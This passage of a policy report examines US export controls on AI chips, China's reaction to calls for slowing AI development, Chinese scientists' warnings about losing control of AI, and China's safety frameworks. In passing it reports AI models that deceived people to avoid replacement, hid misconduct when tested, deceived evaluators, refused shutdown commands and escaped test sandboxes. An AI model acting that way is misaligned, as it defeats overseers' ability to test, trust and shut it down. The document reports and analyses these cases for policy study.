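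On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or other listed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so the rule leaves enough computing power for ordinary business use but very little for training a leading model.

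The rule also applies after a sale, so a data centre that later starts renting computing power above the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that existing providers have 90 days to get one, and that the rule covers data centres that train models for such companies. Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence too, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on.

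The rule on remote access may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because BIS believed it lacked that power. The announcement said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over issuing it. Even if the rule holds, it can't stop distillation. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

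### The Trump administration's version

Like Amodei, Trump wants to stay ahead, but he treats the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

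He did not say what winning would mean. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that the first country to reach something like AGI wins and the other must lose. Even someone who accepts that idea need not oppose safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, and argues that this advantage is large enough for the country to adopt some regulation without losing its lead.

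Trump later became more open to minimal guardrails. On 29 September he and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it as similar to his own proposal for evaluators. The accord sets no limit on how fast companies may advance.

The administration has been less consistent on chips than Amodei would like. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the suspension was part of trade negotiations with China. The next month Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A government that thought a lead in AI was decisive would probably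 not trade part of it for other concessions, so Trump may take his slogan less literally than Amodei takes his own argument.

### Beijing's reply

The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered Amodei within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called on all parties to work together on AI and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Commerce Ministry more bluntly called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". As Stan observes, the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, although Trump had just dismissed the slowdown Amodei wanted. Trump and Amodei did agree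 that the United States should stay ahead of China, which was the part that affected Beijing.

State newspapers made the argument in detail. A commentary in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the *People's Daily*, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Global Times' *Targeting China's AI*, Amodei wants to choke off China's technology first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown on American terms. The commentary accepts that AI could run out of control and calls this a challenge for all humanity. But it argues that cutting China out of the industry would raise that risk, and that China is too large a supplier of AI to exclude.

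The Chinese experts the paper interviewed focused on motives. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. People's Daily Online republished the interviews under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), so the accusation was at least acceptable to the party. China Daily made a similar charge but reached a more conciliatory conclusion. In a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", and it wanted the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

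Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond the state media. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He fears a future like the one in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies hold most of the resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He concludes that the best AI should be open and cheap (translated in Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). In Liu's view, an American lead would bring about the concentration of power that Amodei says he wants to prevent.

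Some of these charges are stronger than others. Amodei openly wants to widen the lead, but his third step depends on agreements with China, so he does not want to exclude it from all rule-making. The commercial motive is harder to judge. Controls on Chinese AI help Anthropic against cheaper rivals, but in September 2025 the company stopped serving firms majority-owned by Chinese companies anywhere in the world, and it must have lost some customers as a result.

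### How defenders of the controls answer

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese objection by asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it from China while denying China advanced chips.

Defenders usually argue first that a lead provides time. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a group of policy researchers argues that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in international negotiations. Amodei similarly argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Without the controls, he says, they could hardly slow down at all, and China would face the same runaway AI as everyone else.

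They also point out that China could benefit from a narrow agreement without approving of the controls. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for example, would protect people in both countries regardless of which had more chips. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. But the two superpowers had roughly equal arsenals by then, and each could hope to hold the other's at its current size. China would be agreeing to limits while behind, and might suspect that the limits would keep it behind.

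The claim about influence also has a gap. Controls are useful in a negotiation if Washington might relax them in exchange for something, but Amodei wants to keep them whatever China does. He could reply that the lead itself gives the United States influence, because a country that is behind has more reason to want the leader to slow down. But that country also has more reason to catch up, and the tone of Amodei's argument may make cooperation harder. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, cites research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat, though the study did not test political leaders.

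So far the defenders can point to one modest success. In September 2026, with the main chip controls still in force, China agreed to a direct line for warning of serious AI incidents. It gave up very little by doing so, far less than it would by accepting a limit on how fast its companies could improve their models.

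## Chinese scientists who warn of losing control

Even the Global Times, in its attack on Amodei, accepted that AI could get out of control. Several of China's leading AI scientists go much further and think a superintelligence could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Some of them wrote this in Chinese years before American companies began to discuss slowing down.

### Zeng Yi's case for going slowly

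Zeng Yi is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, interviewed him, and the newspaper published the full conversation in Chinese on 9 January 2026 as Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence". China Daily published an English excerpt containing Zeng's warning on 12 February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

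Zeng separates AGI from superintelligence more sharply than most Western writers do. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. A superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, and he thinks it would be close to a living being, with its own consciousness. People would find many of its thoughts hard to understand and its actions even harder to control. He says we might hope for a "super-altruistic" superintelligence, but asks what would happen if it turned out to be "super-malevolent".

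Peng objected that earlier technological revolutions also caused upheaval, but people improved the technology, regulated it and came out ahead. Zeng answered that those technologies were tools, whereas a superintelligence may think for itself. Its abilities could magnify even a small gap between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He also expects it to learn bad behaviour from human conduct online. As an early sign, he cites research in which current language models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they recognised a test.

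Until the remedies are ready, he would rather "slow down a bit" than hurry. Developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by attacking their own models, repairing the weaknesses and testing again. But he thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of teaching a model human values, will probably fail with a superintelligence. He would like such a system to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, an idea related to his theory of co-alignment. He also wants an efficient international body to coordinate the rules.

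In 2023 Zeng Yi signed the open letter that asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that six months would not be long enough, as Shen reported in *对话曾毅* (2023). At the time he called existing systems tools that only looked intelligent, and he worried that people would hand them responsibilities that only a person can bear. By 2026 he was describing models that deceive to protect themselves. His fear has moved from the people who use AI towards the AI itself, though he may still believe that these models understand nothing, since deception might not require understanding.

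The *People's Daily* published this view prominently without adopting it. The interview ran on page 7, as a conversation rather than an editorial, and *China Daily* added that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng also put his case in official language, praising Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and calling for "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a party term for preparing for the worst case. Peng complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor, and Zeng replied that every state, but especially developed countries with advanced technology, must avoid building superintelligence blindly. China counts itself as a developing country, so a reader could agree with both of them and still assume that other countries should do most of the slowing down.

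In July 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, published a commentary that is hard to reconcile with Zeng's position. It appeared under the pen name Wen Ping as *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), or "Let technology always be a human tool". Superintelligence as Zeng defines it is more than a tool, so someone who accepted both positions would have to conclude that nobody should build it, which Zeng stops short of saying.

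### Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen

Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2021 he published a paper in Chinese with Gao Wen, the laboratory director who later called human-level AI a distant possibility, and five other colleagues. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through an advisory project.

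Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a system with a will of its own. People could control such a system at first, but it might then design the rules of its own development and improve itself far beyond human understanding. Because it would also choose its own strategies, good behaviour in early tests would not show that it would be reliable later. They conclude that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, would by default end in certain catastrophe.

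Their main technical remedy is to restrict what a system does, since its values are too hard to inspect. Explicit rules would forbid particular actions, and separate monitoring software would interrupt the system if it broke them. In the longer run they want to give the system human values, but they admit that no list of rules could cover every case. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the paper meandering and sometimes confused. The criticism has some merit, because the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to instil values, then in the next paragraph calls recreating the evolution of human values extremely difficult.

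Gao's later remark is compatible with the paper, since a distant danger can still be grave, though a distant danger gives less reason to hurry. Huang is more hopeful than the paper's conclusion suggests. In a 2015 article he imagined a "super brain" less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. He signed the 2023 pause letter, but two years later he argued that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has also called for investing as much in handling the risks as in development, but doubts that this will happen.

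### Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi in Chinese) holds the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and teaches at Tsinghua University. Zhang Ya-Qin is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In October 2023, together with Bengio and Russell, they began the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

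In May 2024 Yao, Zhang and the State Council adviser Xue Lan co-wrote an article in *Science*. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) observes that companies are turning to general systems that can act and pursue goals without supervision, and warns that growing autonomy could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation. The argument does not depend on AI being conscious or malicious, so it is closer to Bostrom's than Zeng's is.

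Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports that scientists including Yao and Zhang met in London that April and asked governments to require tests before release and to delay the most dangerous models. Their statement is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it describes loss of control as a later danger.

Zhang is also enthusiastic about AI. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), Zhang (2024) calls it the engine of a fourth industrial revolution. He expects AI agents to plan their own tasks, write code and upgrade themselves, and lists this as a direction of development. Such upgrading is close to the self-improvement that Alexandr Wang doubts people could control. The essay makes five governance proposals, but their stated purpose is to help bring the technology into full use.

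Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, are not AI scientists, but their standing with officials gives the scientists a way to influence policy that technical papers alone would not. Xue heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and usually works on how institutions should manage a technology that changes faster than the rules. Fu has worked to keep Chinese and American experts talking about AI risks while their governments compete.

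### How the reasoning compares with Bostrom's

Some of the argument comes directly from Bostrom. Liu and colleagues cite his 2014 book for the treacherous turn and for four methods of shaping a system's motives. They also reuse its example of a machine whose goal is to keep people smiling, which might just stimulate their facial muscles. Zeng makes some of the same points without naming Bostrom. Like Bostrom, he thinks a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous in a very capable system, distrusts good test results, and does not assume that intelligence brings goodness.

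Bostrom and Zeng differ over what makes the system dangerous. Bostrom's machine that calculates pi needs neither awareness nor ill will to be a threat. Zeng puts consciousness near the centre of the danger, as does Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, who has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness. The difference may partly be one of vocabulary. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang Bo's term, which contains the ordinary word for consciousness, *yishi* (意识), probably refers to long-term goals, awareness of one's situation and the ability to plan. If so, his view is close to Bostrom's. If he and Zeng mean consciousness literally, their warnings could lead regulators to watch for signs of it and miss an unconscious system that was already evading its overseers.

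Zeng's point about bad behaviour learned from the internet also differs from Bostrom's argument and leads to a different remedy. Developers could reduce such behaviour by choosing better training data, but this might do little about a system that avoids shutdown because staying on helps it reach its goal.

Zeng's hope for a system that becomes moral by itself is the most distinctive part of his case, though Bostrom's book describes a similar idea. In Bostrom's version, designers specify a procedure and the AI uses it to work out its own standards. A model that can hide misconduct during a test could presumably also imitate empathy, and Zeng does not explain in the interview how developers would distinguish real empathy from imitation.

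### The sceptics

Many Chinese experts consider these fears premature. Liu and colleagues cite the mathematician Xu Zongben, who said in 2020 that autonomous intelligence would take decades of work on basic problems, and Zhang Bo himself, who wrote in 2018 that real AI was still far away. Some also doubt that large language models will lead to such AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects these doubts from leading Chinese scientists and describes how China funds other approaches alongside language models, including some that imitate the brain. If the sceptics are right, there is more time for safety work, though AI built another way could be just as hard to control.

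Liang Zheng, Xue's deputy at the Tsinghua governance institute, took a calmer view in the same 2023 *Wenhui Bao* feature as Zeng's interview. He compared intelligence to a ball. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had covered a needle's point on it and large language models had covered the surface, but both were far from the core. He also said that cars had brakes before they were sold in large numbers, and that manufacturers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. Liang admitted that AI was moving unusually fast, but he expected it to remain a tool if regulators kept up. The comparison with cars works as long as society survives each accident and learns from it, which Zeng doubts would happen with superintelligence.

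Other scholars dismiss superintelligence as *huashu* (话术), a word that can also mean a salesman's script. Yang (2026), a philosopher at Fudan University, reports this view in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*. Yang accepts that the industry is using the media to build up the idea, but thinks that dwelling on the hype leads the discussion astray. Companies benefit when investors believe that superintelligence is near, but a company that exaggerates how soon it will build superintelligence may still be unable to control it.

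When state media attacked Amodei, they raised the suspicion that the danger is a pretext for containing China. That suspicion is somewhat plausible in his case, because his plan combines a slowdown with controls on China's chips. It is much less plausible in the case of Zeng, who asks for an international body and says nothing about restricting chips.

### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Chinese-language publications have discussed the risks of advanced AI since at least January 2015, when Huang's article on the super brain appeared in a Chinese book-review weekly. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that his colleagues should not pursue AGI, partly because of the dangers. Huang replied in the next issue that people could not stop at narrow AI. Thomas Mahnken, of an American defence think tank, was therefore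 wrong when he told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks".

Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), argued that ethical codes and self-regulation by companies would struggle to contain the dangers of strong AI. Wang works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang also wrote a long essay on the subject, which Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced to English readers. A year after Wang's paper, Liu and colleagues complained that Chinese academics and companies paid little attention to AGI safety. That was more than a year before the first of the current American chip controls, so it's hard to see what anyone would have gained then by frightening foreigners.

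The English version of Zeng's interview is milder than the Chinese one, which is more direct evidence against the idea that the message is meant for foreigners. China Daily left out the research on deceptive models and Zeng's statement that misalignment and loss of control are the core risks. In Chinese he says that people will find superintelligence even harder to control than to understand, while in English it is "less controllable". The English text also drops the word "developed" from his sentence about the countries with the greatest duty to be careful, so the sentence could include China. The editors may only have been saving space, but they would not have made these cuts if they were trying to scare Americans into slowing down.

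China Daily printed similar excerpts twice that March, both from remarks first made to other Chinese newspapers. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) came from an interview about AI agents that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave to the *China Economic Times*. China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026) came from remarks that Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, made to *National Business Daily*.

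Scientists who warn Chinese audiences about AI may have motives other than conviction. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that some experts may speak up mainly to join an international circle of farsighted scientists, and notes that Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Chinese commentators also tend to avoid some subjects. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays, including *Situational Awareness* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. The summaries were urgent and credible, but often avoided US–China competition and party control.

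How the scientists use their laboratories is probably better evidence of what they believe. Huang's academy has produced little safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China, and Zhou argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability.

### How much influence they have

Xi later echoed the 2021 wording on human control from an expert committee that Xue chaired. This is the best sign of influence, but it does not show that Xue persuaded anyone, since leaders had their own reasons for wanting AI under control.

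The scientists have access to senior officials. On 24 July 2025 Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other guests of the city's World AI Conference, according to the technology news site TMTPost. Hinton had just taken part in the fourth of the dialogues that Yao and Zhang helped to found. There is no record of a policy that changed as a result. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), who works at the Tsinghua security centre that Fu founded, describes scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's speech to the conference, but says they only appeared to agree.

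Similar ideas have reached the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) proposed AI safety rules based on the possibility of an AI "Chernobyl accident", including safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng was a doctoral student there, so the article is evidence of which ideas were circulating, not of what officials had decided.

There is no documented case of these scientists stopping or delaying a Chinese model, and they did not keep long-term risks in the first draft of the national standard for generative AI. Huang claimed in 2025 that the pause letter was why GPT-5 had not yet appeared, but this is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Fudan University's *放心与放大* (2026), a report for the 2026 World AI Conference, found that three years of calls for restraint had produced no obvious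 effect and that competition between models had become fiercer.

Chinese executives also have access to officials. According to the newsletter High Capacity, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a 25-minute presentation in the autumn of 2025 on the company's path to AGI and superintelligence. A few months later Yan Junjie, whose company MiniMax is also trying to build AGI, was invited to a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. The invitation doesn't prove that Yan has influence, just as the Shanghai meeting doesn't prove that the scientists do, but it does mean that officials are also hearing from people who want to go faster.

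## The Chinese government's position: develop AI and keep it under human control

Chinese officials hear from scientists who want to slow AI development and from executives who want to speed it up. The officials say China must coordinate development and security (统筹发展和安全), which for AI means developing it quickly while keeping it under human control. The word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it covers preventing accidents, defending against enemies and maintaining political order.

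### How the two halves fit together

The main domestic text is Xi's April 2025 address to a study session of the Politburo, a group of the party's senior leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and put practical applications first. He also wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

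In the same session, Xi asked for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Chinese leaders often use "controllable" to mean AI that foreigners cannot cut off. Xi probably also had accidents or attacks in mind, because an emergency response system does not make a country independent of foreign suppliers.

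Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, later summarised Xi's statements on AI as making innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). This differs slightly from the "equal emphasis on development and security" in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi launched. Equal emphasis suggests that a government might have to trade one against the other. If security is a baseline, developers can go as fast as they like once they meet it.

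Officials also argue that safety helps AI spread. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, describes a "flywheel" in which innovation produces applications, which encourage more innovation. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), or "Research report on AI safety governance", argues that growth can last only if a "safety core" is built into this flywheel. A hospital, for instance, will not keep using a diagnostic system that leaks its patients' records. Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that development and security must advance together, and officials there called for precise legal "red lines", according to China Daily (2025).

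The current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) serves both purposes. Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, promised that China would continue to prioritise AI development in the plan period (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). Chen presents better AI governance as part of the plan's reforms to the national security system, according to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026).

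This approach works as long as safety can keep up with development, and the officials' own texts give reasons to doubt that. CAICT admits that defences for AI are still at an exploratory stage and that testing has become harder. Chen writes that laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms often lag behind the technology. Supporters of a halt would see these problems as reasons to wait.

### Why officials resist a general slowdown

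When reporters asked the Foreign Ministry on 15 September 2026 about the warnings from American AI researchers, its spokesman Guo Jiakun called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI getting out of control. He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

They also see falling behind as a security risk in itself. Chen lists foreign control of advanced technology among the dangers AI poses to China, and one of his remedies is more research on chips and basic software. A slowdown might reduce the danger of an accident, but by his reasoning it could also prolong China's dependence on countries that restrict what it can buy. Supporters of an American lead make a similar argument about China.

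This explains the resistance better than any declared refusal. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) points out that Chen did not mention the American calls for a slowdown. The doctrine does allow the government to stop a particular product. In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues describe how central regulators soon restricted it in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security. The regulators did not ask anyone to stop developing agents.

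### The State Security minister's list

Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal called it the most senior and most detailed account of AI's security risks that Beijing had yet given. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June. They processed over 140 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. His six risks appear in Chinese in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

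- Hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which would threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security".
- AI makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign spies can gather data with AI, and careless Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products.
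- Countries that lead in AI use export controls, technical standards and closed systems to hold others back.
- Opaque algorithms, misused personal data and automated decisions disrupt the way society is governed, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a decision.
- AI is changing warfare, as Chen thinks the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran has shown.

Loss of control is not one of the six. The fifth comes closest, but Chen's worry there is bias and legal responsibility, not a system that resists its operators. In most of the others, the danger comes from people who use AI against China or deny it the technology.

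His remedies are similarly broad. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists the party's overall leadership first, followed by a platform for supervising AI security, early warnings, regular safety guidance for companies and agencies, and research on chips. Some of these would help with a system escaping control, since a monitoring platform might detect it whatever the cause.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Chen's article shows that Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared human task. He told the New York Times that the article meant China would not compromise on political security to reach an international safety agreement, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. Chen's list fits that reading, but he runs an intelligence agency, so he could be expected to write mostly about enemies. Chen also called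 for "a fair and open international AI rules system", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

Wang Lihong, deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity bureau, had given a different list at a press conference less than two weeks earlier, on 1 September. Wang said that "extreme loss of control" (极端失控) was an emerging risk that called for great vigilance. According to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang cited safety evaluations at large technology companies in which AI agents had got out of their sandboxes (closed test environments) and attacked real systems outside.

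*Shikong* here clearly means an AI system acting beyond its operators' control. But Wang also lists "technological hegemony" and accuses certain countries of inventing test results to discredit other countries' models. An official can therefore fear runaway AI and still suspect the motives of foreigners who warn about it.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The government discusses loss of control in most detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version each September since. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English text published by a European standards project, says the framework is meant to put Xi's 2023 initiative into practice and promote "consensus and coordinated efforts". AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024),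 an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the framework as applying mainly to the private sector.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 15 September 2025, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. It also introduces a way to grade these risks by where a system is used, how widely it is used, and how intelligent it is. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in this version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

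Zhang and colleagues find that the framework describes two kinds of catastrophe. Someone might use AI to help build a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI might escape its creators' control, acquire resources and copy itself. Version 2.0 made "prevent loss of control" one of its governing principles and called for more agreement on a joint response to the danger.

But Version 2.0 also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase refers to people obtaining dangerous knowledge from a model, which can happen without the model resisting anyone. Searching the document for "loss of control" would therefore make it seem more concerned with runaway AI than it is.

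TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's article appeared. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, states that under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the committee updated its classification of risks and adjusted the remedies. The main change concerns AI agents and robots, which the new version treats as separate sources of risk, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on a South Korean news site. The new version also discusses cases in which models deceived their evaluators or refused commands to shut down. These cases are much closer to what Bostrom feared than anything in Chen's article.

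The remedies for agents resemble the way a company manages its staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk operations, and when an agent is retired, its operator cancels its credentials and stops any processes still running. This could prevent many ordinary accidents. For example, an agent that can delete only its own draft files can't wipe a company's customer database. But the method depends on agents being unable to bypass their permissions, and Wang had just described agents that escaped their sandboxes.

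Version 3.0 covers far more than human control of AI. Its risks include illegal content that threatens ideological security, damage to cultural diversity, and limits on carbon emissions. It lists supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent security risk of AI, and its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty. Version 3.0 also includes the catastrophic risks that concern Americans, so OhmyNews overstates the difference when it concludes that for Americans the danger is technology escaping people, while for China it is technology escaping the order of state and society.

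No version of the framework is binding. Zhang and colleagues classify the first two as non-binding guidance, and the third contains recommendations. The framework matters mainly as a source for later rules. In January 2025, TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards based on version 1.0. OhmyNews describes a sequence from the framework to national standards, then industry rules, and finally company practice.

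### What companies must do before release

A Chinese company must follow binding rules to offer a chatbot to the public, but these rules were not written to address runaway AI. The table compares the main documents, drawing on Zhang and colleagues' account for all but the newest version of the framework.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before release, for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
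| Cybersecurity Law (amended October 2025) | Binding | New general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (April 2025) | Recommended national standard | Detailed criteria for training data, testing and monitoring, with 31 categories of risk |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Guidance | Ten types of incident and four levels of severity |
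| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024, updated July 2025) | Voluntary pledge by companies | Safety assessments before release and continued testing afterwards |

To pass the assessment under the Interim Measures, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. The recommended standard explains in detail how to check this, so companies have good reason to follow it even though it is voluntary. Its 31 categories cover content, discrimination, fair business practice, individual rights and reliability. Other binding rules deal with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated material.

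Zhang and colleagues found no requirement to test a model for catastrophic capabilities before release, and recommend that regulators introduce one. A company could therefore pass the assessment without anyone checking whether its model could copy itself to another computer or help a beginner make a pathogen.

The rules also apply too late to prevent some of these dangers. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A similar accident could happen in a Chinese company's laboratory long before the company applied to release anything.

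Voluntary promises fill only part of the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the safety commitments in December 2024, and five others signed the updated version in July 2025. Companies that signed the first version promised red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and checks on alignment. But when Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, surveyed 13 Chinese developers, it found that only three had published the results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

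Western companies have also broken promises of this kind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so. The eight included all three Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues name: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

### Emergency planning

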